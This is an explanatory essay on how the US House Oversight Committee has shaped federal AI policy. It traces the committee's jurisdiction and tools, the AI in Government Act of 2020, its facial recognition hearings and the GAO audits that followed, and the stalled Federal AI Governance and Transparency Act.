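# The House Oversight Committee's influence on US federal AI policy

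## What power does House Oversight have over AI, and what counts as influence?

The Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (House Oversight) is the US House committee that oversees how federal agencies hire, buy, keep records and manage their computers. The House created the committee's first predecessor in 1816 to look into departmental spending, and in 1927 replaced the eleven predecessors that then existed with a single committee. It has renamed the committee often. The historical notes in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives* list the recent names as Oversight and Government Reform from 2007, Oversight and Reform from 2019, Oversight and Accountability from 2023, and Oversight and Government Reform again since January 2025.

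AI falls within House Oversight's remit because federal agencies use it. In June 2019, for example, the committee questioned officials from the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration about the government's use of facial recognition (House Oversight Committee, *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Reform*, 2020). Several other committees also have a claim on AI policy, some of them a stronger one. How far House Oversight can go depends on the House rules, which let it investigate far more subjects than it can legislate on.

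### Where it may write law

House Rule X divides the subjects of legislation among the standing committees, and the Speaker refers each new bill accordingly. House Oversight's list has twelve entries. None mentions AI, but about half relate to the government's own use of it: the civil service, government management, the efficiency of federal operations (including procurement), paperwork reduction, public information and records, and reorganizations of the executive branch. The others include the Postal Service, the census, the District of Columbia, and public holidays.

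Jurisdiction over those subjects lets the committee write bills that make agencies disclose their AI systems, set terms for buying them, create a job category for AI specialists or put a named official in charge. Such a law typically directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, to issue a memorandum telling agencies what to do and by when. It seldom regulates an AI system directly. The General Services Administration (GSA) may help agencies buy and use the technology. Each agency then produces something the public can look up, such as an AI use case inventory, which lists the ways it uses or plans to use AI. Any of these steps can fail, so even a strongly worded law may get no further than OMB.

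Most of what people mean by AI regulation falls outside the committee's listed jurisdiction. House Oversight cannot report a bill that requires private developers to test their models before release, or one that protects consumers from deceptive chatbots, unless the Speaker has referred it there. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, Armed Services handles the Defense Department, and Appropriations handles funding. The one partial exception is procurement. If Congress forbids agencies from buying AI systems that lack a certain safeguard, companies that want federal contracts have to add it, and some may find it simpler to add it for every customer.

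Four other committees make useful comparisons:

- House Energy and Commerce has interstate commerce, consumer protection and communications under Rule X, which makes it the natural home in the House for rules on private AI companies.
- House Science, Space, and Technology has scientific research, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes technical standards for AI.
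- Senate Commerce covers much of what the House splits between those two: the Senate Commerce Committee's *U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* page, archived in 2012, lists interstate commerce and communications, and POPVOX's *Commerce, Science, and Transportation* page shows current subcommittees for consumer protection, technology and data privacy and for science and competitiveness.
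- Senate Homeland Security, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, is House Oversight's nearest counterpart, with the civil service, government information and the organization of the executive branch, plus most of the Department of Homeland Security.

Unlike any House committee, the Senate counterpart also vets presidential nominees. It shares with the Budget Committee the vetting of nominees for OMB director and deputy director for budget, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress*. Senators can therefore ask a future OMB director for commitments on AI policy before voting on the appointment, while House members have to wait until the director is in office.

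Committee jurisdictions overlap. The Speaker may send one bill to several committees, and normally designates one as primary. A bill requiring NIST to write standards for the AI that agencies buy could plausibly go to both Science and House Oversight. This overlap is one reason a single committee rarely earns all the credit for an AI law.

### What it may investigate

Although House Oversight's power to legislate is limited, a clause of Rule X that dates from 1975 lets it investigate any matter at any time, even one that the rules assign to another committee. It could summon the head of an AI company, obtain the company's internal emails about a faulty product and publish what it found, but it would have no authority to report a bill on the subject. The clause requires the committee to make its findings available to whichever committee has that authority, so its investigations of private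 AI can supply evidence for legislation written elsewhere.

The House Oversight Committee has strong tools for gathering evidence. Under its *119th Committee Rules* (2025), the chair can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for testimony or documents, without a committee vote. If the recipient refuses, enforcement needs the authority of the full House. The chair can also order depositions, which are sworn interviews outside a public hearing, after consulting the senior member of the minority party. The committee has had the power to order depositions in the standing rules since 2007, but the House has since granted it to other committees, so it is less distinctive than it was.

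A less familiar tool is section 2954 of title 5 of the US Code, which requires an executive agency to hand over information on matters within the committee's jurisdiction if the committee or any seven of its members request it. Because all seven could easily come from the minority party, the statute gave that party a rare way to get information about, say, an agency's AI contracts. The House ended this in 2023 by requiring that the chair be one of the seven, and it renewed the requirement in 2025.

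The committee does most of its public work in hearings, where members normally get five minutes each to question witnesses. That is seldom long enough to work out an answer, though it is enough to expose a problem. The committee's reports vary in authority. A formal investigative report needs a majority vote, and members who disagree can attach their own views. A staff report needs no vote and may represent only the people who signed it.

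House Oversight can also ask for audits from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies on behalf of Congress. An audit takes much longer than a hearing, but GAO makes recommendations and then checks for years whether agencies have acted on them. Rule X specifically requires the committee to examine GAO's reports and make recommendations to the House about them. At the 2019 hearing on facial recognition, a GAO director testified alongside the FBI, so members could compare the auditor's account with the agency's.

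None of this lets the committee order an agency to do anything. Officials probably sometimes change a policy to avoid a second hearing, but that kind of influence leaves little evidence. AI also has no guaranteed place on the committee's agenda. The chair assigns bills to subcommittees, can take them back, and must approve every subcommittee hearing date. The 2025 rules divide AI in government among several subcommittees, with one covering federal information technology, another procurement, and a third the civil service. Their work competes with the chair's other priorities. The committee's account of its major investigations in 2019 and 2020 includes drug prices, the pandemic, the census, and President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Facial recognition appears much further down, among "additional" activities.

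### How a small bill becomes law

Bills on how agencies manage AI are mostly short, technical and of little interest to voters. They follow a different path from major legislation.

After a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to a committee. If the chair takes it up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. If they approve it, the chair reports the bill, usually with a written explanation of what each part does, but most bills never get this far.

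The House usually passes a reported bill with wide support under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments from the floor and requires two-thirds of those voting. Rule XV, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, confines it to Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays. In 2023 and 2024 the House used it for 681 of the 1,032 measures it considered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025), and the average debate lasted about 12 minutes. Because the text cannot change on the floor, nearly all the bargaining happens beforehand, in the markup or in private. This gives the committee real but incomplete control over the wording. Half of these measures reached the floor with changes to the text as introduced, and some of those changes came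 from informal negotiation after the committee had finished.

The Senate must then pass the same text, which can happen very quickly when nobody objects. According to U.S. House of Representatives records, the FOR VETS Act of 2013, a small House Oversight bill, was introduced in March and reported out of committee in June. The House passed it by 387 votes to 1 in July, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on August 1, and it became law eight days later.

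In 2023 and 2024, the House took up 545 of its own bills under suspension and passed 536. The Senate passed 172, or 32 percent. A single senator can block unanimous consent, and the Senate has too little floor time to hold a full debate on a bill about agency paperwork.

A stalled bill can still become law as part of a must-pass bill. Congress passes a defense authorization every year and, sooner or later, bills to fund the government, and the leaders who negotiate them can add smaller bills that both parties accept. The AI in Government Act became law this way, in a December 2020 spending package. This makes credit harder to assign. The original bill looks dead in the record, although its text is in force under another number. Support for the small bill can't be judged from the final vote, because members were voting on the whole package. And if the Senate had a companion bill, a near-identical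 version moving through its own committee, the negotiators may have used the Senate's text.

### Four tests of influence

Counting a committee's hearings and bills is an easy but poor way to measure its influence. Suppose one committee holds twelve hearings on AI in two years and its members introduce twenty AI bills, none of which reaches a markup. A second committee holds one hearing and reports one bill requiring every agency to publish a list of its AI systems. Negotiators put the text into the defense authorization, and a year later forty agencies have published lists. The first committee leads the count 32 to 2, but only the second changed anything. If the president had already ordered the same lists a month before the second committee's markup, that committee would only have made them harder to abolish, a smaller but still useful achievement.

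Real tallies of bills and hearings have the same weakness. Any member can introduce a bill on anything, and the Speaker refers it by subject, so a committee can have many AI bills without having decided anything about them. House Oversight was the primary committee for 90 of the measures that the House considered under suspension of the rules in 2023 and 2024, more than any other committee. But bills to name federal facilities are often considered this way, and the committee's jurisdiction includes naming post offices, on which its own rules call for spending as little time as possible. In 2019 and 2020 the committee and its subcommittees held 134 hearings, and by the end of December 2020, 16 of its bills had become law, but neither number measures whether agencies did anything differently.

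Four questions get closer to the matter.

The easiest sign of influence to check is whether Congress enacted the committee's text, because the version the committee approved can be compared with the statute. If distinctive definitions, deadlines and duties appear in both, that is strong evidence that the committee wrote them. The evidence is weaker if a Senate companion bill had the same wording, because its drafters could also claim credit.

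One measure of the committee's influence is whether agencies changed what they did, as shown by evidence such as an OMB memorandum, a published inventory, a new official with a budget, or a canceled contract. Agencies can change without a new law, after an awkward hearing or a letter from the chair, so a committee might have this kind of influence without passing a statute. However, it is hard to tell whether an agency has changed its conduct or only its paperwork. For example, an agency that publishes an inventory but leaves out half its systems has complied in form only.

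One sign of the committee's influence is that others take up its findings. GAO might base an audit on a committee report, another committee might turn a recommendation into a bill, or the White House might adopt the idea in an executive order. A citation alone is weak evidence of influence, since official documents cite one another out of courtesy. It is stronger evidence when the later document contains a specific proposal that first appeared in the committee's work.

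The hardest of the four questions is whether the result would probably have come anyway, and the answer can reduce the credit given under the other three. Nobody can know for certain, but some evidence helps: whether the White House was already moving in the same direction, whether another committee had a similar bill further along, and whether the final result contains anything found only in House Oversight's version. Applied too strictly, the test is unfair, because nearly every idea in Washington has several sources and each of them looks dispensable. It is more reasonable to ask what the committee changed. It may have brought the date forward, extended the duty to more agencies, or put into statute a policy that the next president could otherwise have revoked.

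### What "symbolic" can mean

Critics often call a committee's work symbolic, and the word covers three different failures.

A hearing is symbolic if no bill, GAO request, letter to the agency, or change in the agency's conduct follows it. This can't always be judged soon after the hearing, because an audit or a bill can appear two or three years later. A long gap also makes it harder to show that the hearing was the cause.

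A bill can be symbolic because it repeats existing policy. If OMB already requires agencies to keep AI inventories, a bill requiring the same may change nothing for them. But a statute outlasts the administration that wrote the policy, and it may also cover agencies that the policy exempted or set a deadline that auditors can check. A bill that does none of these things only expresses approval of the policy.

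Lastly, a law can be symbolic because nobody carries it out. For example, OMB may miss the deadline for its memorandum, or agencies may file plans that no one reads. The executive branch is primarily responsible for carrying out the law, but House Oversight shares that responsibility. Rule X requires each standing committee to keep reviewing how agencies execute the laws within its jurisdiction, and this duty is central to House Oversight's work. If the committee gets a law enacted but says nothing when deadlines are missed, it leaves its strongest powers unused.

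## How did the AI in Government Act become law, and what did it change?

The AI in Government Act of 2020 assigned work to three parts of the executive branch. GSA had to run a center of AI expertise for other agencies. OMB had to tell agencies how to govern their use of AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets job categories for the civil service, had to define AI jobs and estimate how many people the government would need to fill them. House Oversight held hearings on AI in 2018 and managed the bill in the House in 2020, but there is little evidence that the hearings led to the bill. The evidence that the committee shaped the law's final wording is stronger.

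### The 2018 hearings and white paper

In 2018 Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired House Oversight's Subcommittee on Information Technology, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was its senior minority member. They held three hearings on AI. At the first, in February, Hurd's *Opening Statement* (2018) set the goal of working out what it would take for the United States to remain the world leader in AI.

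The second hearing, in March, was closest to the committee's own jurisdiction. Officials from GSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency described what they were doing with AI. Hurd admitted he had expected to find little use of it in government, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018). Kelly attacked President Trump's proposed cuts to research budgets. The third hearing, in April, covered what government should do about problems such as bias and privacy. Witnesses included people from OpenAI and the Consumer Technology Association.

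On September 25, 2018, the two members published *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), a white paper that put higher federal spending on research first, then took up four challenges from the hearings, including the workforce, privacy and bias. They wanted agencies at every level of government to work with employers, unions and educators on retraining, and the federal government to invest in AI skills for its own staff. They asked federal agencies to check how existing privacy law applied to AI and to update their regulations where necessary. To address bias, they said that agencies using AI for consequential decisions about people should make sure the algorithms are "accountable and inspectable."

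Their least detailed advice was on malicious use, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and faked videos. They wrote that government should consider the possible harms and prepare to mitigate them. They were also cautious about new regulation and wanted a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety of AI products first.

### Did the white paper lead to the Act?

The core of the Act is a GSA center, an OMB memorandum and a new federal job category, none of which appears in these recommendations. The two documents overlap a little, since both deal with federal AI skills and bias, but the Act created no training program and did not require any agency to open an algorithm to inspection.

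The dates also weaken the theory. Senators Brian Schatz, Cory Gardner, Rob Portman and Kamala Harris introduced the first version of the bill, S. 3502, on September 26, 2018, one day after the white paper came out. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, listed nine companies and groups that already supported the bill, including Intel and Microsoft, so a draft had almost certainly been circulating before the white paper appeared. This first version contained the Act's basic design: an expanded GSA office, instructions to OMB and a job category for AI.

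The hearings came earlier, so the senators' staff could have known about them. In March, Keith Nakasone, a GSA official, told the subcommittee about the agency's Emerging Citizen Technology Office, a network of more than 2,000 government managers. The 2019 versions of the bill would have folded that office into the new center. This is the one possible sign of the hearings' influence, but anyone drafting a bill on GSA and AI could have found the office without watching the hearing.

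The Act's origins are easier to trace to the Senate than to House Oversight. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), based its account of AI's risks on testimony from a 2017 hearing of a Senate Commerce subcommittee and cited no House Oversight hearing. Schatz was the senior Democrat on that subcommittee when the first bill appeared. Neither Hurd nor Kelly sponsored the House version. Other people wrote the bill, though the 2018 hearings may have made some members more willing to support one.

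### Two bills and one surviving text

The first bill expired with that Congress. On May 8, 2019, its sponsors tried again with S. 1363, and Representatives Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a nearly identical House bill, H.R. 2575. Meadows was for a time the senior Republican on House Oversight.

The Senate Homeland Security committee acted first, approving a rewritten version of the bill by voice vote on November 6, 2019. The rewrite dropped a proposed advisory board and a central website for agencies' plans, and added a deadline for OMB.

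House Oversight marked up its own bill six weeks later. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2019) lists H.R. 2575 first on the agenda for December 19, 2019, along with 27 other measures, 22 of them about post offices. The committee amended the bill and ordered it reported, according to the Congressional Record, but it seems never to have filed the report, which would have printed the text it approved. LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) shows no such filing in the bill's history, and the index entry in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act* lists a committee report only for the Senate bill.

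The committee's chair, Carolyn Maloney, brought the bill to the House floor on September 14, 2020, under suspension of the rules. Nobody spoke against it, and it passed by voice vote. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), Representative Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, argued for legislating. He said President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI promoted research, training and technical standards but did not set governing policies for agencies that use AI.

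The Senate placed the House bill on its calendar the next day and never voted on it separately. Congress instead included the text as Title I of Division U of a year-end spending package, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 (Public Law 116-260), which became law on December 27, 2020. The enacted version, reproduced in AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), matches the House-passed bill almost word for word but differs in several places from the version the Senate committee had approved.

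| Provision | Both bills as introduced, May 2019 | Senate Homeland Security's version, November 2019 | House-passed and enacted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the GSA center's authority | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Reporting on the center | Annual report to Congress | Annual briefing for two committees | None |
| OMB memorandum | No deadline | 270 days, with a public draft at 180 | Same as the Senate version |
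| Agency plans | Every agency, with yearly updates | One plan from each agency that uses or expects to use AI | A plan, or a statement that the agency does not use AI, after the memorandum and each update |
| Privacy among the values OMB must protect | Named | Named | Not named |
| AI job category | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 18 months |
| Forecasts of AI staff needed | None | 3 and 10 years | 2 and 5 years |

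The Senate committee supplied the law's basic framework. Most of the center's duties, the 270-day deadline, the public draft and the updates every two years appear in the U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020) and became law with little change. The House text then changed the details within that framework, some for the better and some for the worse.

The House text's most useful addition concerns agency plans. Under the Senate committee's version, an agency could have filed just one plan. Under the enacted text, every agency must respond each time OMB updates its memorandum, even if only to state that it does not use AI and does not expect to. The House text also directed OMB to spell out the responsibilities of the officials who manage AI and to cover ways of identifying the data used to train algorithms. The provision on training data is the part of the law closest to the 2018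 white paper, which quoted a witness who wanted such data to be available, but the idea was common by 2020.

Other House changes weakened the bill. They halved how long the center's authority would last, removed its power to hire temporary staff and dropped the annual briefing. Dropping the briefing was odd, since House Oversight was one of the two committees that would have received it. The House also removed privacy from the list of values that OMB's guidance must protect, although McNerney told the House that agencies' plans "must address privacy."

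It is harder to establish who made these changes. Nine months passed between the markup and the floor vote, long enough for private negotiation with the Senate. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate from January 2020, summarized in LegiStorm's *H.R. 2575, AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), described the House and Senate bills as similar and put the cost of each at about $2 million a year. That suggests House Oversight had used the Senate's rewrite as its starting point. On the floor, McNerney thanked House Oversight's staff and three of the bill's Senate sponsors for their work. The committee's staff probably contributed heavily to the final text, perhaps with Senate offices agreeing to it line by line. When the bill was about to become law, publicity from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz still listed the advisory board, which the Senate committee had removed a year earlier.

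### What the agencies did

The AI in Government Act may have had an effect before it became law. GSA created its AI Center of Excellence in October 2019, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote that it had done so "in response to this legislation." The committee was promoting the bill at the time, so its claim isn't conclusive. A White House summit in September 2019 had also found that such centers could help agencies share expertise, which may have influenced GSA. If the committee was right, the bill's sponsors deserve the credit, because neither the Senate committee nor the House Oversight Committee had voted on the bill yet.

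The Act's section on the center expired on December 27, 2025, unless a later law extended it. Expiry ends GSA's duty to run the center and perform the tasks Congress listed. But GSA had set up the center without the Act and could presumably keep running it under its general powers.

OMB missed both of its deadlines under the Act, which required a draft memorandum by June 2021 and a final one by late September of that year. It issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, thirty months late, which delayed the agencies' plans. OPM published a list of AI skills in July 2023, about a year after its deadline.

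In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University broke the Act and two executive orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence that the government had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. The method misses anything an agency did without publishing it, so the true figure may be higher. The figure also combines results for the Act and both orders. However, the Act's central requirement was a public memorandum, so unpublished work could not have met it.

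GAO reached a similar conclusion in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (December 2023), which reviewed 23 agencies. Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, often with gaps or errors in the data. The 2020 executive order had required these inventories, and Congress later wrote them into law in the separate Advancing American AI Act. GAO also found that OMB had still not issued the guidance the AI in Government Act required. OPM had not created or updated a job category for AI, estimated how many AI staff agencies had, or forecast how many they would need. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and those to OMB and OPM largely repeated what the Act had required three years earlier.

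### Did the Act or the executive orders produce the guidance?

The timing and contents of M-24-10 strongly suggest that an executive order caused OMB to issue it, even though OMB cited the Act as part of its authority. President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, giving OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB published a draft two days later and the final memorandum on the 150th day, two and a half years after the deadline Congress had set. Some of the memorandum's most important provisions, including a chief AI officer in each agency, also came from the order and are not in the Act.

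Defenders of the Act can reply that it helps keep AI guidance in place after a president leaves. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. If M-24-10 had rested on that order alone, OMB could have withdrawn it without replacing it. Instead, on April 3, 2025, OMB issued M-25-21 in its place, which cites the Act, keeps the chief AI officers and again requires agencies to publish plans. But Trump had also ordered OMB to revise the earlier memorandum, so the new administration might have kept some guidance even without the Act.

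The repeated plans are better evidence that the Act had an effect. OMB tied them to the statute, and the duty to file again after an update was in the House-passed text but not in the Senate committee's version. Wording from the House bill therefore changed what agencies had to do under two administrations with very different views of AI, though this does not show how much it changed their use of AI.

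The Act also gives OMB wide discretion. It names the subjects that the guidance must cover, such as barriers to adoption and discriminatory bias, but sets no minimum safeguards, so a strict memorandum and a permissive one could both comply. House Oversight later tried to go further with a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), which would have replaced part of the Act.

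For now, OMB must still update the guidance, with the next update due by April 3, 2027. If OMB meets that deadline without a new presidential order to do so, it will be the first time the Act has worked as its sponsors said it would.

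## What came of the committee's later hearings and bills?

House Oversight's facial recognition hearings in 2019 and 2020 did not lead to the law its leaders promised. But they were part of a wider push, and afterward several federal law enforcement agencies began tracking their use of the technology or stopped using it. In 2024 the committee approved a bill on government AI that was much more demanding than the AI in Government Act, but the House never voted on it. The committee's AI hearings since 2025 have mostly exposed disagreements between the parties.

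### The facial recognition hearings

Facial recognition software converts a photo of a face into a mathematical template and measures how closely that template matches others. Agencies use the software to confirm that people are who they claim to be, or to search stored photos, sometimes billions of them, for an unknown suspect.

Elijah Cummings, the Maryland Democrat who then chaired the House Oversight Committee, opened the first of three hearings on May 22, 2019. According to the committee's transcript, he argued that it was "uniquely suited" to the subject because it could look at federal agencies, state and local bodies and private companies together. Its power to legislate was narrower than its power to investigate, which mattered later, when its plans grew to include commercial uses. The witnesses were mostly outsiders, including Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League,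 a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, and a former president of a national organization of Black law enforcement executives.

Members of both parties wanted to restrain the government's use of facial recognition. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the senior Republican, said it was "time for a timeout," according to VentureBeat's *Facial recognition moratorium receives bipartisan support in Congress*. Mark Meadows, who had introduced the House version of the AI in Government Act with Jerry McNerney two weeks earlier, told Cummings that the issue "brings progressives and conservatives together." Cummings expected a bill, and StateScoop's *Bipartisan consensus in place for facial recognition regulation, lawmakers say* reported that he thought the open question was whether to impose a complete moratorium. He was firmer in Roll Call's *Bipartisan thumbs down to facial recognition technology*, where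 he promised to halt government use until Congress had written rules for it. He also wanted staff to examine federal access to local face databases and the federal grants that state and local governments spent on the software.

At the second hearing, on June 4, members questioned the agencies themselves. Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, testified that the FBI had not responded adequately to five of GAO's recommendations on its facial recognition systems, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies' Use of Facial Recognition* (2019). In 2016, GAO had made six such recommendations on privacy and accuracy.

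Cummings died that October, and Carolyn Maloney of New York became chair in November. City & State's *Maloney dives headfirst into facial recognition* (2020) reported that she told the third hearing, on January 15, 2020, that the committee would introduce and mark up a bill "in the very near future." The agreement of the previous spring had been about government use, but Defense Daily reported that Maloney now described a "comprehensive" bill and spoke of protecting consumers. Patterson's *House Oversight Exploring Facial Recognition Legislation* reported that Jordan still wanted to rein in the government but did not want to hold back private companies. Businesses had also started to resist. The day before the hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) told the committee it had "substantial concerns" about any ban or moratorium.

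The promised markup seems never to have happened. In its December 2020 account of its facial recognition work, the House Oversight Committee listed the three hearings and a request to GAO, but mentioned no bill. This may be because a bill that covered private companies was harder for Republicans to support and would have needed other committees to cooperate. The pandemic may also have diverted the committee's attention, since within seven weeks of the third hearing, Maloney and her subcommittee chairs were writing to health agencies about the coronavirus. A bill limited to federal use, introduced in the summer of 2019, would probably have had a better chance.

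### What GAO did with the subject

The request to GAO had more lasting results. On November 25, 2019, five days after Maloney became chair, the committee asked GAO for a comprehensive survey of how the federal government used facial recognition. GAO began work in April 2020 and published *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) in August 2021, addressed to Maloney, Jordan and James Comer, who had become the committee's senior Republican. Of the 24 agencies surveyed, 18 had used the technology in fiscal year 2020. The most common use, at 14 agencies, was letting staff unlock government smartphones. Six agencies had used it to generate leads in criminal investigations, and ten planned to expand their use by 2023. The survey gave a reliable count to members who had called for a timeout two years earlier.

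A separate GAO audit, published two months earlier under the same main title, did more to change what agencies do. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that 20 owned a facial recognition system or used someone else's. Fourteen agencies had used outside systems, such as those of state police or private companies, in criminal investigations. Only one of the 14, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, knew which outside systems its staff were using. Some agencies warned GAO that they could not be sure their answers were accurate, because employees had to recall their searches from memory.

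GAO asked each of the other 13 agencies to do two things: keep track of the outside systems that employees used, then assess the risks to privacy and accuracy. Its follow-up page shows how the 26 recommendations stood in March 2026:

| Status | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 17 | The FBI, for example, issued a tracking policy in 2022 and supplied risk assessments in 2025 |
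| No longer valid | 4 | Four agencies said they had stopped using outside systems or had no plans to use them, so they had nothing to assess |
| Open or partly addressed | 5 | Four concern the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and one the State Department's security service |

Some of these changes are paperwork, but at least two agencies also changed their practices. GAO reported that the Fish and Wildlife Service closed its accounts with its only outside provider and ended its subscription. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators began requiring a director's approval for every use, and said in May 2024 that they had used no outside system since.

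House Oversight deserves less of the credit than the sequence of events suggests. GAO started the law enforcement audit in August 2019, three months before the committee's recorded request, and Maloney was one of six members of Congress who asked for it, along with House Judiciary Committee chair Jerrold Nadler and Senators Cory Booker, Christopher Coons, Edward Markey and Ron Wyden. With that many sponsors, GAO would probably have done the audit without House Oversight. The committee's hearings in May and June 2019 may have helped create demand for the audit, but the only evidence for that is the timing. The committee has a stronger claim to the broader survey, which closely matches its request, but the survey described what agencies were doing without pressing them to change it.

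### The Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act

By 2023 Republicans controlled the House, and Comer, from Kentucky, chaired the committee. Its technology subcommittee held six hearings on AI and related technologies between March 2023 and March 2024. The committee's report on H.R. 7532 named only one of them as having helped it develop the bill. At that hearing, in September 2023, the White House science adviser and technology officials from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security discussed how agencies were using AI. House rules require a report to name such a hearing, so the listing alone proves little. At least one of the others, "White House Overreach on AI," could not have shaped the text because it took place two weeks after the committee had approved the bill.

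Comer introduced H.R. 7532 on March 5, 2024, with Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, and six other members, three from each party. The AI in Government Act had listed the subjects OMB had to cover and left nearly everything else to OMB's judgment. The new bill would have added specific duties to the permanent law on federal information policy.

Its central idea was the AI governance charter, a public document describing a single AI system. An agency would have needed one for any system that was high-risk, as OMB defined the term, and for any system that was trained on, used or produced government records about individuals. The charter had to state:

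- what the system was for, and which official answered for its results;
- who had built it, and under what contract;
- what kinds of data its developers had trained and tested it on, or why the agency could not find out;
- who had audited it, and how the agency continued to test it;
- whether the agency used it to make decisions about people or organizations.

The agency would have had to publish the charter before using the system. GSA would have collected the charters on one searchable website, the Federal AI System Inventory. This would have given the public far more information than the existing AI use case inventories. The committee's report quoted the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, which had found the information in those inventories "inconsistent and unclear."

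The bill would also have required an agency to tell people in plain language when an AI system had made or meaningfully influenced a decision such as denying them a benefit. The agency would have had to adapt its appeals process so that they could get a review that did not depend on the AI. Every two years, each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, would have checked whether the charters existed and were up to date, and reported to House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security. GAO would have periodically evaluated the whole arrangement. Contractors that supplied AI systems would have had to give agencies the information they needed for the charters.

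Under the bill, OMB would have decided what counted as high-risk, and therefore how many systems needed charters. The duties on notice and appeals applied only "as necessary and appropriate," wording that a reluctant agency could have used to do very little. Systems used only for research needed no charter, national security systems needed only a nonpublic one, and an agency head could skip publication with OMB's approval if the agency told Congress and the inspector general. One clause appears to contain a drafting error. It required agencies to update a charter "not less than 30 days after" a significant change, which literally sets a minimum wait, but the committee's explanation makes clear that it meant within 30 days.

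Members of both parties praised the bill at the markup on March 7, 2024, and the committee approved it 36 to 3 (House Oversight Committee, 2024). Comer said earlier laws and executive orders had given agencies "disjointed and sometimes contradictory directives," MeriTalk reported. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, also supported the bill. In *House Oversight's Federal AI Governance & Transparency Act Is Right Approach*, NetChoice vice president Carl Szabo wrote that the bill brought in "needed safeguards and oversight without overly constraining innovation," though it still needed changes. The group singled out the public charters and the inspector general reviews. Its support is evidence that government suppliers could accept the disclosure rules, but an industry group had little reason to object because the bill placed most of its burdens on agencies.

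### Why it went no further

The committee did not file its formal report until December 18, 2024, more than nine months after the vote and about two weeks before that Congress ended. The bill went on the calendar of measures awaiting a floor vote that day, which is the last action recorded for it in govinfo (2024), the government's archive of official documents. By then the House had almost no time to pass the bill, and the Senate had no time to do so through its normal process.

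The late report is only part of the explanation. The House had passed the AI in Government Act under suspension of the rules, apparently without a committee report, so House leaders could have done the same for H.R. 7532 at any time from March onward. The committee was not waiting for a cost estimate either, because the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had published one on March 25. The bill had 36 votes in committee and sponsors as politically far apart as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Clay Higgins, so it looked like a natural candidate for quick passage. It seems not to have been a priority for anyone who controlled the schedule.

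The CBO's estimate may also help explain why few people felt urgency about the bill. The office expected existing executive orders and memoranda to satisfy most of the bill's requirements. It put the cost of the charters and reports at $6 million from 2024 to 2029, a small sum for a government-wide requirement. OMB issued M-24-10 three days after the estimate came out, which probably made the case for a statute look even weaker.

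That reasoning held only as long as the executive branch kept the same policies. When OMB replaced M-24-10 under President Trump in 2025, it was largely free to choose what to keep. If H.R. 7532 had been law, OMB could still have narrowed the definition of high-risk, but it could not have abolished the charters, the central inventory or the inspector general reviews. The bill was therefore less redundant than the CBO's $6 million estimate made it look.

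In July 2023 the committee approved a smaller bill, the AI Training Expansion Act, which would have extended AI training for procurement staff to other federal managers and technology employees. It did not become law in that Congress either.

### The hearings of 2025 and 2026

On June 5, 2025, the full committee held a hearing called "The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence." Most witnesses talked about what agencies could gain from AI. Bruce Schneier, a security expert invited by the Democrats, warned about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. He argued that DOGE had put sensitive federal data at risk by taking it out of agencies and feeding it into AI systems. Democrats tried to have the committee subpoena Elon Musk, who had led DOGE, but the Republican majority blocked them. Federal records and computer systems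 are central to the committee's jurisdiction, so it could have pursued Schneier's warning without Musk by questioning the agencies that held the data. The subpoena fight made such a bipartisan inquiry less likely.

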